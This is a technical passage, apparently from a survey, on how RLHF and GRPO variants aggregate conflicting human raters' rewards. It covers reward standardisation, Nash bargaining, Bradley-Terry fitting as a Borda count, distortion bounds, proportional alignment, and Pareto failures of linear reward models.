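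Two variants of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) use this kind of standardisation. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Ordinary GRPO adds up each output's rewards and then standardises the totals across the group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) standardises each reward separately and then adds them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does the same and then standardises the sums across the whole training batch, which doesn't change their order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists normalise-then-sum as an option in TRL, a software library for training language models.

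The rewards in these two papers measure objectives, such as correctness and format, and standardising them separately solves a real problem. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores tended to vary more, so they dominated the total under ordinary GRPO, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. A language model judge preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were standardised separately. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 6.3% in accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition.

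If the rewards belong to raters, standardising each rater's rewards separately determines how much each person's gains count. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two sampled outputs, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Standardising each rater's rewards for a pair and adding the results is therefore equivalent to a majority vote. In a group of A, B, C and D, the sums are 1.83, −0.93, −0.31 and −0.59, so A wins instead of D.

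*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that two outputs with the same total reward can receive different advantages under this method. It presents this as a benefit because training can then distinguish outputs that trade the rewards off differently. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) says the normalisation still weights the rewards implicitly. Both descriptions are accurate, but a utilitarian who trusts the original units has no reason to want outputs with equal totals treated differently.

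Ichihara and colleagues prove that their ordering is invariant to a separate shift and a separate positive rescaling of each reward. Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds for rules with this invariance. The standardised sum has no dictator and satisfies weak Pareto, so it must violate IIA. Using a more sophisticated formula to normalise over the candidates would not avoid this result.

Standardising after combining the raters' rewards is less harmful. It leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, but it affects how much each prompt counts in training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendations scored by the share of people who named an item. With 40 respondents, matching an item that only one named can earn the same advantage as matching an item that all 40 named. The paper's experiments suggest this is a worst case rather than a typical result.

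Developers can also avoid comparing units. GOPO, another method in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, replaces the rewards in a group with their ranks. *GPDPO* (2026) trains only on pairs in which one output is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Ordering such a pair requires no comparison between rewards, and a third output cannot reverse the order. In a test on mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, a stricter version that required improvement on every reward reached an accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 61.8% for a version that ordered outputs by a single combined score. Such pairs may be rare when the rewards come from different raters rather than different objectives. No pair among A, B, C and D qualifies, so GPDPO would not train on any of them.

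### Using a reference policy as zero

A fixed standard removes the influence of the other outputs in the sampled group. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps a running mean and standard deviation of past rewards for each group of users with similar preferences, and measures new rewards against those. The other sampled outputs then have almost no effect, but the policy's past outputs do. If those resembled *c*, *b* could beat *a* even when *c* is absent.

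A developer can also use the reference policy as the standard, subtracting each rater's expected reward for that policy's answers to the same prompt. This cancels the unknown constant $c_i(x)$, and the result measures how much the rater gains when the model moves away from the reference policy. The developer must subtract before combining the raters' rewards. Park and colleagues also subtract a reference reward, but from the combined reward, which leaves each rater's zero unchanged.

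Suppose the reference policy produces A, B, C and D equally often, so the three raters' expected rewards are 4.25, 5.25 and 7.5. Measured against these baselines, every output gives at least one rater a loss. The minimum selects C, whose largest loss is 1.5, instead of B. The product can't sensibly rank outputs with negative gains, but it can rank policies that leave no rater worse off in expectation. The best of these produces A about 57% of the time and D otherwise, which raises the expected rewards to about 5.6, 6.0 and 8.7.

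This is John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, in which people receive a fixed outcome, the disagreement point, if they fail to agree. The solution maximises the product of their gains over that point. Adding a different constant to each rater's rewards doesn't affect the result, because the constants cancel when the gains are calculated. Multiplying each rater's rewards by a different positive constant doesn't affect it either, because every product changes by the same factor. The rule avoids dictatorship by giving up IIA, since changing the rewards for an output that the reference policy often produces can change how two other outputs rank.

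The disagreement point also protects whoever benefits from the existing model. If the reference policy always produced D, rater 3 would already receive 19, and any other policy would lower that. Bargaining would therefore never move away from D, even though rater 1 receives only 1 and rater 2 receives only 2.

Park and colleagues mention a version that doesn't need a reference policy. It uses each rater's lowest reward as zero and maximises the product $\prod_i (r_i - \min r_i)$. Among the four outputs, C wins with a product of 40, and A and D score 0 because each is some rater's least favourite. Adding a fifth output that every rater gives −100 has the same effect as adding 100 to every reward, so the winner changes from C to D even though nobody would choose the new output.

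### Asking for more than comparisons

Rating on a fixed scale does not guarantee that raters share a zero and a unit. *PEBS* (2026) starts from the observation that annotators use a scale of 0 to 100 differently: some use only part of it, some spread their scores widely, and some start from a different baseline. The method estimates a shift and a scale for each rater, and pulls these estimates towards values typical of the group. This is sensible if the differences are scoring habits. But a rater may give low scores because the chatbot serves them badly, and correcting the baseline then erases a difference that should affect the minimum across raters. Asking everyone to rate a few shared examples with known consequences could help separate the two explanations.

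Response times offer evidence about how strong a rater's preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold and then chooses. A stronger preference makes the evidence accumulate faster, and a more cautious person has a higher threshold. Strong preferences and caution both make choices more consistent, but a strong preference shortens the response time and caution lengthens it. In the simplest version of the model, if two raters choose *a* equally often and one takes four times as long, the slower rater's preference is half as strong. The paper reports that an estimator using response times matched one that knew the threshold, while an estimator using choices alone levelled off at a persistent bias. Comparing raters still assumes that their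 evidence is equally noisy, and slow readers may appear to have weak preferences unless the developer subtracts reading time.

A different approach ranks whole policies. Zhong and colleagues cite 2024 work by Alamdari and others that combines policies using the geometry of their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's score for a rater can then be the share of all possible policies that the rater likes less. Changing the zero or unit of the rater's rewards doesn't affect that share, so nobody gains influence by using larger numbers or answering more consistently.

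With only *a* and *b* available, a policy is a probability of producing *a*. For a rater who prefers *a*, a policy that produces it 70% of the time beats 70% of all policies, whatever the gap between the rewards. If *c* is also available, the policies form a triangle whose corners are "always *a*", "always *b*" and "always *c*". For raters 1 and 2 in the earlier example, always *b* beats 90% of the triangle's area, because *c* is so bad that most mixtures containing it are worse than *b*. Always *a* beats 100%, 100% and 0% of policies for the three raters, and always *b* beats 90%, 90% and 100%. Always *b* has the higher average share, although always *a* would have it if *c* weren't available.

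## Bradley-Terry training as a Borda count

Suppose we score each alternative by the share of other alternatives that each rater likes less. The scores are then unaffected by differences in the zeros and units of raters' reward scales, but they depend on which alternatives are available. Ordinary RLHF has the same strength and weakness, because when developers fit one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons, the model ranks outputs by Borda count, which is an output's average probability of winning a comparison.

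### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda order

Let p(a, c) be the share of raters who prefer output *a* to output *c*, counting indifferent raters as half, so that p(a, a) = ½. With *m* outputs, the Borda count of *a* is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c} p(a, c).$$

The sum includes *a* itself, which adds the same ½ for every output and so doesn't affect the order.

The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each output any number. Under these conditions, training minimises

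$$-\sum_{a \ne c} p(a,c)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2.$$

The second term is a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists even when raters are unanimous.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For output *a*, this gives

$$\lambda\, r(a) + \sum_{c \ne a}\Big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) - p(a,c)\Big] = 0.$$

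We can add the missing term for *c* = *a*, because σ(0) − p(a, a) = ½ − ½ = 0. Moving the win shares to the other side gives

$$\lambda\, r(a) + \sum_{c} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = m \cdot BC(a).$$

The left-hand side is F(r(a)), where $F(t) = \lambda t + \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$. F is the same for every output and increases with *t*, so r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b), which proves the theorem. If λ is zero and a best fit exists, the equation means that the model must predict as many wins for each output as that output had.

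*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adds that the fitted rewards are the only solution to these equations. Average win rates therefore determine the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Two populations that disagree about individual pairs will get identical reward models if their average win rates match.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, but they assumed that choices really follow a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and three co-authors published a version close to the modern one in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who also credit similar 2014 results by Rajkumar and Agarwal, contributed the application to hidden context, including differences between raters.

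### When the conditions fail

With limited data, observed frequencies replace the true shares. The proof still works if every pair occurs equally often, but the ranking is subject to sampling error in the win rates.

Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any procedure that draws the two outputs in a pair independently from the same distribution, not just for uniform sampling. When the distribution is not uniform, the Borda count becomes a weighted average in which opponents that are drawn more often count for more.

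The theorem can fail if the developer chooses pairs in some other way. Suppose that, of ten raters, seven prefer *a* to *b*, seven prefer *b* to *c*, and six prefer *a* to *c*. Over all pairs, *a* wins 13 comparisons, *b* wins 10 and *c* wins 7. But if the developer compares *a* and *b* only with a fixed baseline, *c*, the fitted reward for *a* is higher than that for *c* by ln(6/4) ≈ 0.41, and the reward for *b* is higher by ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The model ranks *b* first, although *a* has the highest Borda count and most raters prefer *a* to *b*.

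The third condition fails in every real reward model. A neural network shares parameters between outputs, so changing one reward changes others, and the fitted order can differ from the Borda order even with unlimited data. The developer can then no longer rely on the proof of Pareto below.

Before training, some developers show each pair of outputs to several raters and keep only the majority's choice as the label. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks outputs by the number of pairwise majorities they win.

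### Percentiles in place of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count is a kind of mean. Let $F_i(x)$ be the share of outputs to which rater *i* gives a reward below *x*, counting outputs with a reward of exactly *x* as half. With *n* raters,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\big(r_i(a)\big).$$

Borda count replaces each reward with its percentile on that rater's own list, then averages the percentiles. For example, three raters might give outputs A, B, C and D the rewards (9, 9, 1), (4, 4, 4), (3, 6, 6) and (1, 2, 19). Each rater's favourite has a percentile of 0.875 and the least liked has 0.125. Rater 3's reward of 19 for D counts as only 0.875, so D scores (0.125 + 0.125 + 0.875)/3 = 0.375.

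If a rater's rewards roughly follow a bell curve, a reward's percentile rises steeply in the middle and flattens at both ends. Extreme rewards therefore count for less than they would if the rewards were averaged. This limits the influence of fanatics, but also of people with a great deal at stake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of the users of the chatbot for college applicants might come from high-income families. If mentioning the Pell Grant lowers the reward of each high-income user by 1 unit and raises that of each low-income user by 20, the mean reward rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But only 20% of users prefer the answer that mentions the grant, so training gives that answer a reward ln 4 ≈ 1.39 lower than the other's. The gap would be the same if mentioning the grant raised each low-income user's reward by 5 units or by 500.

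Errors in the users' choices don't help the answer with the grant much. If users choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, high-income users pick that answer 27% of the time and low-income users almost always pick it, so it still wins only 42% of comparisons. The last step of training magnifies this disadvantage. With β = 0.1 and choices without errors, a policy that starts out giving both answers equally often ends up giving the one with the grant about a million times less often than the other.

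### When comparisons reveal the mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the mean reward rank outputs in the same order if each reward is the output's mean plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every output. The proof also requires that small differences between two deviations be possible. Under these conditions, if *a* has a higher mean than *b*, it beats *b* more than half the time and beats any third output at least as often as *b* does, so its Borda count is higher.

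As with distributional preference learning, the assumption of independence suits random errors of judgement better than lasting preferences. Some outputs are also more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three types of rater:

| Share of raters | Reward for *a* | Reward for *b* | Reward for *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
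| Mean reward | **6.0** | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | **0.60** | 0.33 |

A majority agrees with the mean on every pair: 60% prefer *a* to *b*, 60% prefer *a* to *c*, and 90% prefer *b* to *c*. Borda count still ranks *b* first, because *b* beats *c* by a much wider margin than it loses to *a*.

No method that uses only pooled comparisons can always rank alternatives correctly by mean reward. Suppose every rater gives *a* a reward of 0 and always chooses the alternative with the higher reward. In one population, half the raters give *b* 3 and half give it −1, so its mean is 1. In another, half give it 1 and half give it −3, so its mean is −1. In both populations, *b* wins half its comparisons with *a*. A method that uses only these results must rank *a* and *b* the same way in both populations, so it gets the order wrong in at least one. Halpern and colleagues note that the difficulty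 remains when raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, because the logistic curve compresses large differences in reward.

*The Sign Estimator* describes this compression for a linear reward model whose differences in features follow a normal distribution. Pooled training then recovers a weighted average of the raters' preferences, in which each rater's weight is the average variance of that rater's choices. A choice between evenly matched outputs has a variance of 0.25, while a choice that goes one way 95% of the time has a variance of 0.0475. Decided raters therefore get less weight than they would in a true mean of rewards. (This is the reverse of what happens when a developer fits each rater's rewards separately and then averages them, which gives extra influence to consistent raters.)

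A rater with very strong preferences still influences training, but that influence is bounded, just as a percentile can't exceed 1. The rater's weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so weight times strength levels off at a constant. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that training ignores the most decided raters in the limit.

### The sign estimator

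The same paper proposes the sign estimator as a remedy for populations whose disagreements are symmetric. It replaces the ordinary training loss with a count of the comparisons in which the rejected output has the higher reward, and chooses the reward function that minimizes this count. If the reward function is unrestricted and all pairs are equally common, this is the objective of Kemeny's voting rule, which selects the ranking that agrees with as many pairwise choices as possible.

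The sign estimator works because, if the raters' reward differences between *a* and *b* are spread symmetrically around their mean, a majority prefers *a* exactly when the mean difference is positive. The mean's ranking then agrees with the majority on every pair, and no ranking can do better. Borda count can still fail under this symmetry. Suppose rewards for *a* and *b* are normally distributed, with means of 1 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 8 and 0.3, and every rater gives *c* a reward of 0. Output *a* beats *b* 52% of the time and *c* 55% of the time, but *b* beats *c* 95% of the time. Borda count therefore ranks *b* first, while the sign estimator correctly ranks *a* first.

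The stated assumption is slightly too weak for the proof, because it makes each output's rewards symmetric around their mean, but not the differences between two outputs' rewards. Suppose three raters give *a* the rewards (1, 4, 7) and *b* the rewards (3, 6, 0). Both sets are symmetric and *a* has the higher mean, 4 to 3, but two of the three raters prefer *b*. The stronger condition holds if preferences follow a joint normal distribution, a standard model in economics. It fails in the Pell Grant example, where a few people gain a lot and many lose a little. There the sign estimator matches the majority's preference, as Borda count does.

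The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a linear reward function to each person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true preferences from 63° under standard training to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 12% to 8%. With two groups, the clustering method from MaxMin-RLHF also beat standard training, but it did not beat the sign estimator.

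The simulated preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the result suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry. But real raters' preferences may be less symmetric than those simulated by one language model. The method also learns slowly. Its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving that error takes eight times as much data.

### Borda's axioms

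The percentile formula makes most of the verdicts easy to prove.

- Strong Pareto holds. If a rater likes *a* at least as much as *b*, then *a* does at least as well as *b* against every output on that rater's list, so its percentile is at least as high. If the rater strictly prefers *a*, its percentile is higher, because *a* also beats *b* itself. Averaging over raters preserves the advantage.
- Anonymity holds, because the average doesn't depend on the raters' order. (Each rater must supply the same number of comparisons.)
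- Reinforcement holds. The Borda count for a merged group is the average of the two groups' counts, weighted by size.
- Independence of unconcerned raters holds, as shown earlier.
- Pigou-Dalton fails even in its weak form. Suppose two raters give *a* (2, 8), *b* (4, 6) and *c* (1, 7). Output *b* differs from *a* by a transfer to the worse-off rater, but *a* wins three comparisons and *b* only two.
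- IIA and pairwise majority consistency fail.

A small election shows the last two failures. Three raters have the ranking *abc* and two have *bca*. The table gives the Borda scores for these rankings and for three variations.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rankings | 6 | **7** | 2 | *b* |
| Two raters change *bca* to *bac* | **8** | 7 | 0 | *a* |
| Output *c* is absent | **3** | 2 | – | *a* |
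| Two raters report *acb* instead of *abc* | **6** | 5 | 4 | *a* |

In the original case, *b* wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five raters prefer *a* to *b*. The majorities form the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, so Borda count violates pairwise majority consistency. In the second case, two raters move *c* to last place. No rater changes the order of *a* and *b*, but *a* now wins, so Borda count also violates IIA.

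Bradley-Terry training reproduces the first result. When the model is fitted to all three pairs, the reward for *b* is about 0.31 higher than the reward for *a*, so the model predicts that *b* would beat *a* 58% of the time, while the true figure is 40%. When the model is fitted without *c*, the reward for *a* is 0.41 higher than the reward for *b*.

The choice of *b* is defensible because every rater ranks it first or second, whereas two rank *a* last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and mention the standard criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says instead that the rule can give too little weight to a majority's intense preference. The rankings alone can't settle whether *b* is the better choice, because they don't record how strongly each rater prefers one answer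 to another. If the first three raters give *a* 10 and *b* 9, and the other two give *a* 0 and *b* 10, then *b* has the higher mean, 9.4 to 6. If all five give *b* only 1 and the scores for *a* stay the same, *a* has the higher mean, 6 to 1.

### The responses that the model happens to sample

In RLHF, the losing output *c* matters more than it would in an election, because a language model, rather than a nomination process, determines which candidates appear and how often. When *a* and *b* are equally common in the example, *b* ranks above *a* only if *c* makes up more than 20% of the sampled outputs, even though every rater prefers *b* to *c*. A developer can therefore reverse the ranking of two good responses by filtering out weak ones before collecting comparisons, or by sampling from a better model, even if raters' preferences stay the same.

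Defenders of Borda count reply that IIA is too strong. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), the economist Eric Maskin proposes a weaker axiom. It lets the ranking of two options depend on how each voter orders them and on how many other options the voter places between them, since a larger number suggests a stronger preference. Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with Arrow's other conditions, equal treatment of voters and of options, and some milder requirements. The second case in the table doesn't violate the weaker axiom, because two raters moved *c* from between *b* and *a*, leaving no options between them.

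Maskin's argument is more convincing for elections than for sampled text. If a model writes ten versions of *c*, those two raters' lists will have ten outputs between *b* and *a*, although neither rater prefers *b* any more strongly than before.

Such near-duplicates are common in language-model outputs. Suppose the developer samples distinct wordings equally often and raters don't care which wording they get. If *a* and *b* each have four wordings and *c* has one, *c* makes up 11% of the sample and *a* ranks first. If *c* also has four wordings, it makes up a third of the sample and *b* ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble others in the sample. Each output's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. The ranking then depends on how the developer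 measures distance between texts.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the last row of the table, two of the three raters who favour *a* pretend to prefer *c* to *b*, and *a* wins. During RLHF, they would only have to mark *c* as better whenever they compared it with *b*.

A theorem that Young proved in 1974 explains why a developer may accept these defects. He showed that Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners that satisfies four conditions:

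- neutrality: the rule treats all options alike;
- reinforcement, in a form that covers ties: if two groups have any winners in common, those are the winners for the combined group;
- faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the rule picks that voter's favourite;
- cancellation: if every pair of options is tied, all options win.

Any neutral rule that uses only pooled comparisons must meet the last condition, even though it looks the least natural. If every pair is tied, the data don't distinguish one output from another, so the rule must rank them all equally. So a developer who has only pooled comparisons, treats outputs alike and wants an output that wins in separate countries to win when their data are merged must either use Borda count or give up choosing the rater's favourite when there is only one rater.

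Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, apart from changes of scale, Borda count is the only scoring rule that a developer can compute from pooled comparisons. A scoring rule gives points for each position in a ranking. Counting first places is another scoring rule, but pooled comparisons don't determine its result. Two raters with the rankings *bac* and *cab* produce the same pooled comparisons as two with *abc* and *cba*, since every pair is tied in both cases. Yet counting first places gives a tie between *b* and *c* for the first two raters, and between *a* and *c* for the others.

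### How much mean reward Borda count can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much mean reward can be lost by training on comparisons. They assume that each rater's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a rater chooses *a* over *b* with probability σ(η(r(a) − r(b))), where a higher η means more consistent choices. An alignment method's distortion is the best possible mean reward divided by the mean reward the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

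If each rater supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2 for some population. For example, let η = 5, and suppose that one output among a great many gives 10% of raters a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Each of the other outputs gives that 10% a reward of 0 and the remaining 90% a reward of 0.044. Against any other output, the special one wins 99.3% of the time among the 10% and 44.5% of the time among the 90%, so it wins half the time overall. The other outputs also tie with one another. The comparisons don't distinguish the special output from the rest, so any method will almost certainly select one of the others. The mean reward is then 0.04 instead of 0.1, a ratio of 2.5.

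Borda count does worse than the best possible method. Gölz and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty its distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most a constant times η². These bounds don't depend on the number of outputs. Dai and Fleisig note that Borda's distortion is unbounded in classical elections, where voters make no errors. Random errors help because they carry some information about how strongly people feel, but this information disappears as η rises and the errors become rarer.

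Limiting the KL divergence from the reference policy makes the result worse. The sizes of the fitted rewards then matter as well as their order, and the distortion of RLHF grows at least exponentially with η, even compared with the best policy inside the same limit. If the developer doesn't draw the two outputs in a pair independently, distortion can be unbounded for a fixed η. These are worst cases, and the earlier experiment with simulated Americans suggests that typical losses are much smaller. The bounds also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from many kinds of users.

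### Regularisation and rules without a reward

A KL penalty doesn't remove Borda's dependence on other outputs. In the example with five raters, suppose β = 1 and the reference policy produces *a* and *b* equally often. If the comparisons included *c*, the trained policy will produce *b* about 1.4 times as often as *a*. If they didn't, it will produce *a* 1.5 times as often as *b*. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves more generally that Borda count still fails key social choice axioms when developers regularise towards a reference policy.

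The same paper finds that regularisation does improve the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, the unbeaten policy that Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find. That method uses the pairwise results directly instead of fitting a reward. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies the von Neumann winner with the voting rule maximal lotteries, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes that rule as a replacement for a single reward. With the five raters above, the rule always selects *a*, with or without *c*. If three raters rank the outputs *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, it selects each output a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is about η/2, the lowest possible, and that a KL limit doesn't raise it.

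### Proportional alignment

Both Borda count and maximal lotteries let a narrow majority decide everything. If 51% of raters prefer *a* to *b* and there is no KL penalty, the trained policy always produces *a*. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose two axioms against this. The first, population-proportional alignment, requires

$$\pi(a) \ge \alpha\, w(a)$$

for every output *a*, where w(a) is the share of raters who rank *a* first and α is a positive number that may depend on the population. The second, population-bounded manipulability, limits how far a group can raise the probability of its favourite by misreporting. The limit must rise with the group's size and may reach 100% only if the group is the whole population.

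Borda count violates both axioms, although it satisfies Pareto and monotonicity (moving an output up a rater's list never lowers its probability). Picking a random rater and producing that rater's favourite output satisfies all four axioms, but a developer can't do this with pooled comparisons because they don't show which output each rater ranks first.

Kim and colleagues estimate the shares instead. The raters who rank *a* first prefer it to every other output, so w(a) can't exceed u(a), the lowest of *a*'s win shares. Their method produces each output with a probability proportional to this upper limit, and satisfies all four axioms. For the five raters, the limits are 0.6 for *a*, 0.4 for *b* and 0 for *c*. These add up to 1, so the policy matches the true shares. In the earlier example where half a population gives three outputs the rewards 1, ½ and 0 and the other half reverses them,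 all three limits are ½. The policy therefore produces each output a third of the time, although nobody ranks the middle one first.

The method also limits manipulation. A group with a share *w* of the raters can't push its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2, so a group with 40% of the raters can't push it above 70%. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group's average gain from misreporting was 0.061 under Borda count and below 0.001 under a version of the new method.

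No rule can be proportional and also always choose an output that beats every other by majority. In the film test, the proportional policy's choices beat randomly chosen films 60% of the time, compared with 78% for Borda count. But the policy gave each film a probability of at least 49% of its share of first places, whereas Borda count gave some people's favourites no chance. Results were less clear for a language model with 3 billion parameters. Training it on preferences about expertise gave an α of 0.143 with the method and 0.132 with ordinary DPO.

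Ordinary RLHF can also be proportional, at least for two outputs. If a share *p* of raters prefers output *a*, the fitted reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). When the reference policy produces both outputs equally often and β = 1, the trained policy produces *a* with probability *p*. With β = 0.1, it produces the output preferred by a 51% majority 60% of the time, and the output preferred by a 60% majority 98% of the time. The strength of the KL penalty, β, therefore determines how often the model gives answers that a minority prefers, even though developers usually set it to prevent reward hacking.

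## When a fitted reward model breaks Pareto

The proofs that Bradley-Terry training follows Borda count and satisfies Pareto both assume a reward function that can give each output any number. Suppose every rater prefers *a* to *b* and the data contain equally many comparisons of every pair. If the fitted reward for *b* were higher, swapping the two rewards would lower the training loss, because *a* always beats *b* and wins at least as often as *b* against every other output, so the fit couldn't be the best one. But a real reward model computes its rewards from shared parameters, so it may be unable to make that swap.

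Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia proved in 2020 that Bradley-Terry fitting satisfies Pareto when no features restrict the rewards. They also found violations of pairwise majority consistency, but these relied on comparing some pairs more often than others. Ge and colleagues showed that when rewards depend on features, both axioms can fail even if every pair is compared equally often.

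### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues call their model linear social choice. Each output *c* has a feature vector $x_c$, a list of *d* numbers such as a language model's internal representation of the text. Each rater *i* has a parameter vector $\theta_i$, and the rater's reward for an output is the dot product $r_i(c) = \theta_i \cdot x_c$, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. An aggregation rule takes the rankings that these rewards produce and must return a feasible ranking, meaning one that a single vector θ can produce.

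Classical voting theory doesn't require a ranking to come from a linear reward, and this requirement can exclude most rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three outputs and one feature, which has values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward must rise or fall with the feature, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. If the feature is length, no linear reward can rank the medium-length answer first.

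Restricting rewards to linear functions has no effect when there are few outputs. With *d* features and at most *d* + 1 outputs in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), a linear reward can produce any set of reward gaps, so the results for unrestricted rewards apply. Reward models normally have to score far more than *d* + 1 outputs.

We can see what changes from the condition that the best-fitting θ satisfies. If *p*(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, and all pairs are equally common, then

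$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} \Big[\sigma\big(\theta\cdot(x_a - x_b)\big) - p(a,b)\Big]\,(x_a - x_b) = 0.$$

This is one equation for each feature. With unrestricted rewards there was one for each output, which made each output's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Here only totals weighted by features have to match, so an error in one comparison, even one on which all raters agree, can cancel errors in others.

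### How a unanimous preference gets reversed

Suppose that each rater who ranks *a* above *b* adds ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) to the training loss. For Bradley-Terry, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ). Ge and colleagues prove that choosing a linear reward to minimise the total loss violates both Pareto and pairwise majority consistency if

- ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0), and
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

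The first condition excludes losses that reach their minimum when all outputs have equal rewards. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential losses.

The proof starts with three outputs, whose features are (2, 1) for *a*, (1, 1) for *b* and (0, 0) for *c*. A share *p* of the raters, more than half, ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, and the rest have the reverse ranking. Output *c* always has a reward of 0, but *a* and *b* can have any rewards, because setting θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a) produces them. For a suitable *p*, every best fit has θ₁ above some positive number and θ₂ below a fixed bound. With the Bradley-Terry loss and *p* = 2/3, the best rewards are about 0.94 for *a* and 0.47 for *b*, so θ is about (0.47, 0) and the fitted model ignores the second feature.

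The next step adds a near-copy of each output. The copies *a*′ and *b*′ differ from *a* and *b* only in their first feature, which is lower by a small amount ε. The copy *c*′ has the features (−ε, δε), so its reward exceeds that of *c* by ε(δθ₂ − θ₁). This difference is negative at the best θ for the three original outputs if δ is small enough. The majority now ranks the outputs *a*, *a*′, *b*, *b*′, *c*′, *c*, and the minority ranks them *c*′, *c*, *b*′, *b*, *a*′, *a*, so everyone prefers *c*′ to *c*.

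If ε were 0, each copy would have the same features as its original. Every comparison between the originals would occur four times, and the comparisons between an output and its own copy would add a constant to the loss, so the best θ would not change. The loss changes continuously with ε, so for small ε the best θ stays close to that value and still ranks *c* above *c*′.

The violation doesn't require a very small ε. The table shows the result for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, where two thirds of the raters have the vector (1, 4) and the rest have (−1, 0). The best-fitting θ is about (0.42, 0.09).

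| Output | Features | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.929 |
| *a*′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.887 |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.507 |
| *b*′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.465 |
| *c*′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | **0.1** | **0.1** | −0.038 |
| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The example also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two thirds of the raters share one feasible ranking and the fitted model returns a different one. (The published proof gives the majority the vector (1, 1), which ranks *c* above *c*′. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect vector and that correcting it is possible. The vector (1, 2/δ), which is (1, 4) in the table, works.)

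*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* attributes the violation to a limit on the length of θ. When raters disagree about a comparison, a large predicted reward gap raises the loss because it makes the minority's choices very improbable. Disagreement in enough directions therefore limits how long θ can be, and the fit chooses the direction of θ that lowers the loss most within that limit. Comparisons between outputs with very different features affect this choice more than a comparison between two near-copies.

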